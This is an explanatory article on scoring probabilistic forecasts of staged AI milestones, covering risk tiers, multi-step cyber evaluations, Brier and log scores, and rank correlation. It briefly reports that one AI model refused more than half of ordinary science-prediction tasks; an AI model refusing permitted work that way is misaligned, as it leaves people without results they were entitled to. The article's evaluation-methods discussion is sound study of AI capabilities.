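# Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts of Staged AI Capability Milestones

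## What is being forecast when AI progress comes in stages?

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence concern ordered outcomes, such as the risk tier a developer assigns to a new model or how far a model gets through a task with many steps. A *staged milestone* is an outcome that falls into exactly one of several ordered stages. A probabilistic forecast of a staged milestone gives every stage a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Once the outcome is known, a score measures how well those probabilities matched the stage the model reached. Such scores include the Brier score, the log score and the ranked probability score. Statisticians also use rank correlation, which measures only how well the predicted order of cases matches the actual order. These measures can give different results about which of two forecasters did better.

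In staged AI progress, a *tier* is a named level on an ordered scale of capability or risk, and a *gate* is a test or threshold that a model must pass before the next gate counts. A scale with three tiers has two gates.

### Risk tiers and multi-step tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for deciding what precautions a model needs. They apply in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High when it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical when it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity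 in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The two thresholds make three stages (below High, High, and Critical). A model at High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at Critical needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

All three stages appear in the results for a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, at High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. The cybersecurity tier was still open on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra and that it had rated earlier models High. Anyone forecasting Astra's cybersecurity tier that day had to divide probability between High and Critical, with perhaps a little for below High.

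A tier is also a judgement by the company. In biology, Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. It treated the model as High as a precaution. Astra crossed none of the thresholds on the four tests for Critical. Forecasting a tier therefore means forecasting what the company will conclude from such evidence, and a forecaster could judge the model's abilities correctly but still get the tier wrong.

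The stage is easier to identify in a multi-step evaluation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

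A staged forecast would show the spread of outcomes, which the average of 22 hides. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average. A forecaster who understood the model well would have put substantial probability on step 32, more on the stages well below that, and possibly very little on step 22 itself.

Models can also stall at a particular point. In July 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 (anyone can download and run it) kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI could not tell from the trajectories whether such stalls come from a lack of skill at one step or from trouble sustaining a long plan. The difference matters for forecasting because a model that gets past a single obstacle may go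 a long way, whereas weak planning would also lower its chances at every later step.

Evaluations of this kind soon stop being informative. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the two models had solved a harder range with stronger security controls in every completed run, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never solved it. When every new model completes all the stages, nearly all the probability belongs on the last one, and the exercise no longer separates good forecasters from poor ones.

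The order of the stages can come from the task or from a rule. The Last Ones is a chain of attack steps, so the task sets the order. ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI ran on Astra, uses a rule. It has 16 capability flags in five tiers, from reaching the vulnerable code to running arbitrary code on the target. A model that runs arbitrary code gets credit for all 16 flags, including any it never demonstrated, because the evaluators decided that the top stage implies the lower ones.

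### A stage, a number or a date

People forecast AI progress in at least two other forms, and one survey included all three. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey from the end of November 2024 to January 2025 and collected forecasts from 421 people. Epoch AI, a research group, later analysed the results.

| What the survey asked for | Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
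| A stage by a fixed date | Will OpenAI report a system at High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk by the end of 2025? | 30% | Yes |
| A benchmark number | What will be the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025? | 40% | 40.7% |
| A date of arrival | By what year is there a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | About 2030 | Open |

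The percentages in the first two rows mean different things. The 30% is a probability, and a score can compare it directly with what happened. The 40% is a guess at a quantity, with no statement of how sure the forecasters were, so the obvious check is how far off it was. (Epoch AI counted the risk question as a Yes although OpenAI had replaced its tier scheme in the meantime.)

Going from 40% to 41% on FrontierMath means solving one more problem in every hundred, and so does going from 60% to 61%. Stages such as High and Critical have an order but no defined distances between them, so nobody can say whether the gap between High and Critical is larger than the gap between High and the stage below it. An evaluator can turn a benchmark score into stages by choosing cut-offs, for example below 25%, 25% to 50%, and above 50%, but then 49% counts the same as 26%.

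A forecast of when a capability will arrive has no deadline, so the question can stay open for decades. It also depends heavily on definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. They also point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's calibration. Stages with a fixed deadline are attractive because forecasts about them can usually be resolved on that date.

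Date forecasts can be converted into stage forecasts. If a forecaster gives a full distribution of arrival dates for each gate, the probability that the date falls before the deadline is the probability of having passed that gate by then. A stage forecast cannot be converted back into dates, because a forecast for the end of 2025 leaves open what will happen in 2026. Numerical trends do not supply the dates either without further assumptions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete at 4.7 months, as of February 2026. Two later models beat that trend by a wide margin, and the institute cautioned that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

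### One forecast written in three ways

The following example illustrates all the scores discussed later. A model faces three gates in order, so it can pass 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them. Two forecasters give probabilities, and the model then passes the first two gates and fails the third.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage probabilities (passes 0, 1, 2, 3 gates) | 0.05, 0.35, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.35, 0.05, 0.50, 0.10 |
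| Reach probabilities (gates 1, 2, 3) | 0.95, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.10 |
| Conditional pass probabilities (gates 1, 2, 3) | 0.95, 0.63, 0.17 | 0.65, 0.92, 0.17 |

Both forecasters gave 0.50 to what happened. They differ only in where they put 0.30 of the remaining probability. Forecaster A put it on one gate, which is next to the true outcome, and Forecaster B put it on zero gates.

The *reach probability* of a gate is the probability that the model passes at least that gate. For A, the reach probability of gate 2 is the probability of passing exactly two gates plus the probability of passing three, or 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. Adding the 0.35 probability of stopping after one gate gives a reach probability of 0.95 for gate 1. Subtracting one reach probability from the previous one recovers the probability of a single stage, so the probability of passing exactly one gate is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.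 The 30% answer to the survey question about "High or higher" is a single reach probability, so we can't tell from it how the forecasters would have split the 30% between High and Critical.

The *conditional pass probability* of a gate is the probability that the model passes it, given that it passed all the earlier ones. For A, this is 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, at gate 2 and 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.17, at gate 3. Multiplying the conditional probabilities in order gives the reach probabilities. This form suits a forecaster who knows something about one obstacle, such as the step at which GLM-5.2 stalled. However, a conditional question has an answer only if the model has passed all the earlier gates.

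All three forms carry the same information, so a forecaster can use whichever is most convenient. Reach probabilities can never rise from one gate to the next, because every model that passes gate 2 has also passed gate 1. If a forecaster gave 0.50 for gate 1 and 0.60 for gate 2, the probability of passing exactly one gate would be 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, which is impossible. Forecasters can easily make this mistake when they answer a separate survey question about each gate. Conditional pass probabilities can either rise or fall between gates. B's conditional probabilities rise from 0.65 to 0.92, which reflects a belief that gate 1 is the hard one and that a model that clears it will probably clear gate 2 as well.

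### What a score has to do

A score should leave forecasters with no reason to report anything other than what they believe. Some natural-looking scores fail this test. Take a single yes/no question, whether a model will pass a gate, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7. Suppose the score is the absolute error, the plain gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), with lower scores better. An honest report of 0.7 costs 0.3 if the model passes and 0.7 if it fails, so the expected score is

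0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

A report of 1 scores 0 if the model passes and 1 if it fails, for an expected score of 0.30. The expected score for any report *r* is 0.7 − 0.4*r*, which falls until *r* reaches 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming a certainty they do not have.

The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which removes the incentive to report 1 instead of 0.7. The honest report of 0.7 now has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a report of 1 still has 0.30. For any report *r*, the expected score is 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)², so any departure from 0.7 gives a higher, and therefore worse, expected score.

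This property is called *strict propriety*. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the forecast evaluation package scoringrules, defines a score as proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. A score that gave everybody 5 points whatever they said would be proper but not strictly proper, and it would be useless. Because both definitions concern expected scores, an overconfident forecaster can still beat an honest one over a handful of questions. If the model does pass the gate, the forecaster who said 1 gets a better Brier score (0) than the honest one (0.09).

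Strict propriety is a property of the score, while calibration and discrimination describe the forecaster. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the gates to which a forecaster gives 0.60, models should pass about 60%. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher forecasts to cases that turn out higher. A forecaster can have either one without the other. Suppose ten models attempt a gate and six pass. A forecaster who gives all ten a probability of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination. Another gives 0.30 to each of the six that pass and 0.20 to each of the four that fail. This forecaster discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because the events given a 30% chance happened every time.

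The average Brier score is 0.24 for the first forecaster and 0.31 for the second, so the one who could not tell the models apart scores better. The second forecaster's list would still be much more useful to someone who needs to pick which models to test first.

*Skill* is improvement over a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "no change" or the market price. It is commonly calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average score to the baseline's, so a perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. If the baseline is a probability of 0.50 for every model, with an average Brier score of 0.25, the calibrated forecaster above has a skill of 0.04 and the discriminating one −0.24. Skill depends heavily on the choice of baseline. For Astra's cybersecurity tier, the "no change" forecast was that it would stay at High, which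 was wrong, so a forecaster needed only moderate confidence in Critical to beat it.

A good measure of staged forecasts should give better scores to people who know more, and it should not reward people for reporting probabilities they don't believe. It also has to fit the decision that the forecast is for. According to the scoringrules documentation, the ranking of competing forecasters generally depends on the score, and users should pick one that reflects what they think makes a forecast good. Forecasts A and B show why the decision matters. If new safeguards become necessary once a model passes gate 2, the two forecasts are interchangeable, since both give that event a probability of 0.60. If the safeguards become necessary at gate 1, the forecasts differ, since A gives that event 0.95 and B only 0.65.

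## What does rank correlation measure, and what does it miss?

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same cases, one from the forecasts and one from the outcomes. It is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average for random orders. Unlike Brier scores, higher values are better.

Rank correlation needs several cases, because a single outcome has no order. It cannot score a forecast of Astra's cybersecurity tier alone, but it could score a forecast of all three of OpenAI's ratings for Astra (cybersecurity at Critical, biology and chemistry at High, self-improvement below High). Anyone who ranked the three areas in that order would have scored 1, whatever probabilities they gave them, and a random ordering would have been right one time in six.

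Each case also needs a single number to rank it by. For a staged forecast, the obvious choice is the expected number of gates reached, which is the sum of the reach probabilities. This is 1.65 for Forecast A and 1.35 for Forecast B. The expected number doesn't show how the probability is spread. A forecast split evenly between zero and three gates has the same expected value, 1.5, as one split evenly between one and two.

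The choice of number used to summarize each forecast can change the ranking. Consider a model with a 60% chance of passing no gates and a 40% chance of passing three, and another that is certain to pass one. The first model ranks higher by expected value (1.2 versus 1) but lower by median (0 versus 1). *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) describes the same problem in medical statistics, where different summaries of a predicted survival curve can rank patients differently.

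### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

*Spearman's rho* replaces the forecasts and the outcomes with their ranks and looks at how far apart the two ranks of each case are. If *d* is that difference and there are *n* cases without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

*Kendall's tau* looks at pairs of cases. A pair is concordant if the forecasts put the two cases in the same order as the outcomes do, and discordant if they put them in the opposite order. Then

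tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Tau is easier to interpret. Without ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − tau)/2, as *A review on ranking problems in statistical learning* (2019) sets out, so a tau of 0.6 means 20% of pairs are in the wrong order.

Rho squares the differences in rank, so it penalises large misplacements more heavily. Suppose a forecaster ranks four models and gets two of the six pairs wrong. If the mistakes are two separate swaps of neighbours, rho is 0.6. If both come from placing one model two positions too high or too low, rho is 0.4. Tau is 0.33 in both cases.

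### A perfect score for poor forecasts

Four models attempt three gates and pass 0, 1, 2 and 3 of them. Two forecasters have each given an expected number of gates passed for every model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean error | Rho | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | | |
| Forecaster C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecaster D | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

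Forecaster C has a perfect rank correlation but misses by 1.3 gates on average. An expected number of gates can't be smaller than the reach probability of gate 1, so C gave the strongest model at most a 40% chance of passing one gate, and that model passed all three. Anyone who relied on C to decide where safeguards were needed would have been badly unprepared. Forecaster D misses by about a third of a gate on average but scores lower on both rho and tau.

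Rho and tau use only the order of the forecasts, so any change that preserves the order leaves both unchanged. C could divide every number by a thousand and still score 1. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, note that rank-based measures therefore assess discrimination, or "potential" predictive ability, and that judging a forecast's actual value takes different methods.

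Rank correlation also ignores how far apart the forecasts are. D's only ordering mistake was to put model 2 ahead of model 3, by a tenth of a gate. Had D expected 1.7 gates from model 2 instead of 1.9, rho would have risen from 0.8 to 1, while the mean error would have fallen only from 0.35 to 0.30. With so few models, a high rho is easy to get by luck. There are 24 ways to order four models, and a random order gets a rho of 0.8 or more one time in six.

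Calculating the *area under the curve* (AUC) at each gate can show where an ordering went wrong. A gate's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen model that passed had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen model that failed. D's AUC is 1 at gates 1 and 3 but 0.75 at gate 2, where one of the four pairs is in the wrong order. Gneiting and Walz propose a weighted average of these values as an overall measure. In this example the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives D a score of 0.9. When no outcomes are tied, the weighted average is always (rho + 1)/2. C's AUC is 1 at every gate, so the separate AUCs don't reveal C's problem either.

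### When several models share a tier

A scale with three tiers can't separate six models, so ties are common in staged outcomes. For rho, the usual remedy is to give tied cases their average rank and then calculate an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For tau, the usual remedy is *tau-b*, which changes the denominator:

tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs not tied in the forecasts × pairs not tied in the outcomes).

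Suppose four of six models end up below High, one at High and one at Critical. Six of the 15 pairs of models are tied. Forecaster E correctly expects the four lowest models to share a tier but swaps the top two. Forecaster F gives each model a different number, in an order that fits the outcome.

| | Forecaster E | Forecaster F |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs predicted correctly, counting ties | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
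| Rho with average ranks | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Tau | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |

E made one mistake and F made six, if predicting a difference between two models in the same tier counts as a mistake. Plain tau still scores F higher, and tau-b scores them almost equally. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on judging automatic measures of translation quality, uses an example with the same counts and finds the same problem, which is that existing versions of tau give no credit for correctly predicted ties.

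Whether F deserves the penalty depends on what the score is for. A forecaster who gives one model a 10% chance of reaching High and another a 20% chance has not claimed that they will end up in different tiers. The AUC leaves out pairs with tied outcomes, so F's order is perfect by that measure.

Ties in the forecasts can also leave the score undefined. If a forecaster gives every model the same number, the denominator of tau-b is zero. A "no change" baseline that puts every model at High therefore has no rank correlation, and nobody can measure skill against it. Undefined scores can also distort averages. *Ties Matter* reports an experiment in which sorting one measure's scores into a few equal-width bins greatly raised its average correlation, but fewer groups had a defined correlation after binning, so the two averages covered different data.

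### Which order should a forecaster submit?

Rank correlation rewards forecasters for submitting a particular order, whereas a strictly proper score rewards them for reporting the probabilities they believe. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau can reward different orders for the same beliefs.

Suppose a forecaster is sure that model Y will pass two gates and model Z will pass one. Model X has a 60% chance of passing all three gates and a 40% chance of passing none. The true order, from best to worst, will therefore be X, Y, Z with probability 0.6 and Y, Z, X with probability 0.4.

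| Order submitted | Expected rho | Expected tau |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Y, X, Z | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A forecaster who wants a high rho should put Y first, and one who wants a high tau should put X first. Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*, proved the general rule for rho, which is to order the cases by expected rank. Y's expected rank is 1.6 and X's is 1.8, because X might come last. The expected tau of a list depends only on the probability that each case beats each other case. X beats both Y and Z with probability 0.6, so it goes first. (Voting theorists know the same contrast as the Borda count, which adds up points for each position, against the Kemeny rule, which minimises pairwise disagreements.)

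Under either measure, the list reveals only whether the forecaster's probability for X is above or below a threshold, not that it is 60%. Under tau, X belongs at the top whenever its chance of success is above one half, so a forecaster who is 51% sure submits the same list as one who is 99% sure. Under rho, the threshold is two thirds.

### Who gets there first, and who gets there by the deadline

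When gates have arrival dates, forecasters can also predict which models or developers will reach a threshold first. Medical statisticians have a standard measure for such predictions, the *concordance index* or C-index, which is the share of pairs in which the case with the higher predicted risk had the event first. A score of 50% is no better than a coin flip.

The C-index can score a wrong model above the true risks when the forecast is about whether an event happens by a deadline. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, constructed a population in which everybody has the same 63% risk of an event by year 1, but the event tends to come very early or very late for some people and close to year 1 for others. Because the true risks are all equal, a forecaster who reports them gets a C-index of 50%. A wrong model that gives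 people different risks gets 61.9%.

The wrong model scores better because the C-index compares the forecasts with the order of the event times, while the forecasts concern whether the event happens by year 1. The same mismatch arises if a forecaster gives each developer a probability of reaching Critical by the end of 2027 and a judge scores those probabilities against the order in which the developers got there. The forecaster may then score better by reporting something other than the true probabilities.

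Blanche and colleagues recommend an AUC that compares cases where the event happened by the deadline with cases where it happened later. This measure is proper in the sense that no forecast can score better than the true risks, but it is not strictly proper, since halving every probability gives the same AUC. Gandy and Matcham (2022) later proposed a repaired version of the concordance index itself in *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk*.

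It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers heavily overuse concordance measures, which can lead to misleading comparisons of models. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) tested this concern on three published models from outside medicine. One, which predicts hard-drive failures, had a reported C-index of 0.958 but underpredicted failures by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months and 2.1 points at 36 months. However, they found no significant evidence of ranking inversion, in which the C-index favours the wrong model, when they tested for it directly.

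### When the order is what matters

Rank correlation measures only discrimination, which is how well forecasts put cases in the right order. Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models*, point out that a model can have a perfect C-index, which measures ranking, and very large errors in its predicted survival times, or the reverse. For some decisions, the order is what matters. They give the example of liver transplants, where the patient at the highest risk of death should be treated first.

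A team that evaluates AI models can face a similar choice. If it has time to test only two of the four models in the example above, it would pick models 3 and 4, the two strongest, using C's list, but models 2 and 4 using D's. C is the better forecaster for this decision, despite the much larger mean error.

A forecaster who misjudges the overall pace of progress can also still get a high rank correlation. For example, one who expects every model to get half as far as it does can score 1. This helps in AI forecasting because people may understand which tasks or models are ahead without knowing how quickly the whole field will move, and a score that mixes the two kinds of knowledge can hide the first. A mistake about the pace also tends to make the forecasts all too low or all too high, which can leave their order intact.

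Finally, a rank correlation does not need distances between stages, which OpenAI's tiers lack. The mean error of 1.3 gates, by contrast, treats every gate as an equal step. (Rho does treat the distances between ranks as equal, but these depend on how many models fall in between.)

### Ordering experiments, benchmarks and AI systems

Three recent studies had AI models rank outcomes. None used staged milestones, but they show how much rank measures can reveal and what must accompany them.

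*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents descriptions of real laboratory experiments and asked them to rank the experiments by result, for example from lowest to highest reaction yield. The agents could search the web and run calculations for up to eight hours. The score was Spearman's rho, averaged over the groups of experiments in a task. On 100 public tasks, 13 combinations of model and settings had average scores from 0.227 to 0.478, after adjusting for which tasks each one completed. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, but it refused more than half the tasks, so its result is based on 44 tasks.

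Tu and colleagues also set a chance threshold for each task by drawing 4,000 random rankings and taking the score that only 5% of them exceeded. The median threshold was 0.44, but for the 17 tasks with fewer than seven experiments it was between 0.71 and 0.80. A rho of 0.6 would therefore beat chance on a typical task but not on a small one. The agents exceeded the threshold on 34% to 52% of their tasks. Forecasts of AI tiers often cover only a handful of models, so their rank correlations need the same check.

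Averages can also hide large differences between questions. On a private task about ten battery electrolytes, all 13 agents scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when they ranked the electrolytes by conductivity. When they ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they tolerate, no agent scored above 0.07, and one scored −0.55.

A forecast can rank benchmark results fairly well but predict the scores only roughly. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and asked other language models to predict each score from a written description of the test. On results from 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 points for always guessing the mean. An error of that size could easily put a predicted score on the wrong side of a 25% or 50% cut-off.

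Park and colleagues then compared pairs of results that differed only in which part of a benchmark the model had taken. GPT-5 put well over half of these pairs in the right order, and it did better when the true scores were further apart. In one case, GPT-4o scored 65% on word puzzles meant for live radio and 6% on harder puzzles that listeners had a week to solve. GPT-5 forecast 68% and 14%, so a benchmark designer could have used its forecasts to see which set would be too easy.

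In the third study, *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked three language models to estimate how often a named AI system would answer a benchmark's questions correctly. Each model put 77% to 80% of 4,181 pairs of systems in the right order. Ranking the newer system higher was right for 64% of pairs. Without ties, these figures would correspond to a tau of 0.54 to 0.60 for the language models and 0.28 for release dates. Large benchmarks supply most of the pairs, and when every benchmark counts equally, the language models' range drops to 71% to 75%.

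Much of this performance may come from memory. The systems in that comparison all came out before the language models' training ended, and in a related test Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well from the system's name alone (81.7%) as from a full description (82.0%). On eight benchmarks released after its training, Claude's share of correctly ordered pairs was only 2 percentage points higher than the share from ordering by release date (90% interval −1 to +6). A high rank correlation on past results is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can order future ones.

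Shan and colleagues also checked whether the estimates led to better probabilities. In trial runs of a forecasting competition with hidden benchmarks, they used Claude's estimates to set the probability that a system would answer each question correctly, before seeing any of its answers. Forecasting 50% for every question gives a Brier score of 0.250, and their forecasts averaged 0.199.

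## How do the Brier and log scores judge a staged forecast?

Unlike rank correlation, the Brier and log scores can judge a forecast for a single model, and they depend on the size of the probabilities. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

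### The two formulas

Let p(j) be the probability that a forecaster gives to stage j. Let o(j) be 1 for the stage the model reached and 0 for every other stage. Then

Brier score = sum over all stages of (p(j) − o(j))²

log score = −ln p(s), where s is the stage the model reached.

A forecaster who gave the true stage a probability of 1 gets a Brier score and a log score of 0. One who was certain of a wrong stage gets the maximum Brier score of 2 and an infinite log score.

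Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected to get a better score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier counted the squared gaps for both rain and no rain, so his scores for yes/no questions are twice those from a single squared gap. Some people at the Bureau criticised the new score, which Brier put down partly to misunderstanding and partly to their disillusionment at finding how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence.

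The log score is almost as old. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

### Why honest reports have the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes the probabilities q(j) but reports p(j). At any one stage, the squared gap is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. Its expected value is

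q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Adding up the stages gives

expected Brier score = sum of (p(j) − q(j))² + sum of q(j)(1 − q(j)).

The forecaster's report affects only the first sum, which is the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities. An honest report makes this distance zero and any other report makes it positive, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The expected log score also has two parts:

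expected log score = sum of q(j) ln(q(j)/p(j)) − sum of q(j) ln q(j).

Again, the report affects only the first sum, which statisticians call the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. It can't be negative, because ln x is never more than x − 1. Setting x = p(j)/q(j) shows that minus the divergence is at most the sum of p(j) − q(j), which is at most zero. Since ln x equals x − 1 only when x = 1, the divergence is zero only when every p(j) equals q(j).

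If a forecaster believes forecast A's probabilities but reports forecast B's, the expected Brier score rises by 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, from 0.615 to 0.795. The expected log score rises by 0.58, from 1.09 to 1.68.

Unlike the log score, the Brier score gives the same expected penalty for reporting 1% when you believe 10% as for reporting 10% when you believe 1%. On a yes/no question, that penalty is 0.0081. The log score's expected penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0.144 for the understatement and 0.071 for the overstatement. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) cites a proof by the economist Reinhard Selten that the Brier score is the only scoring rule with this symmetry. There is a case for preferring the log score's asymmetry for rare and dangerous stages, since understating the risk is usually the worse mistake.

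### Why forecasts A and B tie

In the running example, the model passes two of the three gates. A's Brier score is

0.05² + 0.35² + (0.50 − 1)² + 0.10² = 0.385.

B has the same four numbers with the first two swapped, so B's Brier score is also 0.385. Both forecasters gave the true stage 0.50, so both have a log score of −ln 0.50 = 0.693. Yet B put 35% on the model failing at the first gate, compared with A's 5%.

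The Brier and log scores ignore the order of the stages, so shuffling the stage labels in both the forecast and the outcome would leave both scores unchanged. Astra's cybersecurity tier turned out to be Critical. A forecaster who had been certain of High and one who had been certain of below High would both have a Brier score of 2 and an infinite log score. The ranked probability score, which uses reach probabilities, would give the first forecaster a better score because High is closer to Critical.

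A and B would not have tied if the model had stopped somewhere else. If it had passed no gates, A's Brier score would have been 1.285 and B's 0.685, and if it had passed exactly one gate, the two figures would have been reversed. Over many similar models, the forecaster whose probabilities were closer to the true frequencies would score better. Either score can therefore be used to identify the better forecaster eventually, but ignoring order can increase the number of outcomes needed.

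The Brier score does depend on how a forecaster divides the probability among the wrong stages. Multiplying out the squares gives

Brier score = 1 − 2p(s) + sum of p(j)²,

and the last sum is smallest when the probabilities are even. As Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, point out, the Brier score prefers wrong probability to be spread evenly instead of concentrated on one outcome.

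This preference can produce an odd result for staged milestones. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.50 to the true stage and 0.50 to the stage next to it. Another gives 0.45 to the true stage and splits the rest evenly among the other three. The second has the better Brier score (0.40 against 0.50), despite giving less probability to the true stage and more to stages far from it. The first has the better log score (0.69 against 0.80). Bickel notes that students tend to see such reversals as unfair when teachers use these scores to mark exams. The log score can't produce them because it is *local*, meaning it depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, it is the only strictly proper score with this property, apart from rescaled versions of itself.

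### The log score, one gate at a time

The log score ignores order, but a forecaster can still calculate it by following the gates in order. Let c(1), c(2) and so on be the conditional pass probabilities. A model that passes exactly two gates must pass gate 1, pass gate 2 and fail gate 3, so the probability of that stage is

p(2) = c(1) × c(2) × (1 − c(3)).

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

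−ln p(2) = −ln c(1) − ln c(2) − ln(1 − c(3)).

Each term on the right is the log score of a yes/no forecast about one gate. The log score for the stage is therefore the sum of the yes/no log scores over the gates the model attempted. If the model passes every gate, the sum has no failure term.

| Gate | Result | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passed | −ln 0.95 = 0.051 | −ln 0.65 = 0.431 |
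| 2 | Passed | −ln 0.632 = 0.460 | −ln 0.923 = 0.080 |
| 3 | Failed | −ln 0.833 = 0.182 | −ln 0.833 = 0.182 |
| Total | | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The table shows how two quite different forecasts tied. B did much worse at gate 1 but made up the whole loss at gate 2. Comparing many forecasts this way could show which gates each forecaster understood.

It also helps with long evaluations, such as AISI's 32-step simulated attack. If a forecaster gives every step a 95% chance and the model completes exactly 11 steps, about where GLM-5.2 stalled, the log score is 3.56. The 11 successes contribute 0.56 in total, and the failure at step 12 contributes 3.00. The forecasts for steps 13 to 32 don't affect the score because the model never attempted them.

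An evaluator who cares more about some gates can give their terms more weight. The weighted score is still strictly proper if the weights are positive and fixed in advance, because honest probabilities get the best expected score at each gate the model attempts. Hilfiker and colleagues prove strict propriety for a related family of log-type scores on branching trees, such as the categories and subcategories of an image classifier. A series of gates is a simple tree with two branches at each gate, one for stopping and one for continuing.

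Dividing the total by the number of gates attempted breaks propriety, because that number depends on the outcome. A model that fails at gate 1 has its score divided by 1, and one that reaches gate 3 has its score divided by 3, so early failures count for more. A forecaster who believes A's probabilities would then do best to report about 0.12, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.08, which raises the probability of immediate failure from 5% to 12% and makes passing exactly one gate look more likely than passing exactly two. Dividing by the number of models avoids the problem.

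The Brier score has no matching breakdown. Summing the yes/no Brier scores of the conditional probabilities over the attempted gates gives 0.166 for A and 0.156 for B. This sum also rewards honest forecasting, but it is a different score, and B does better on it.

### How much small probabilities matter

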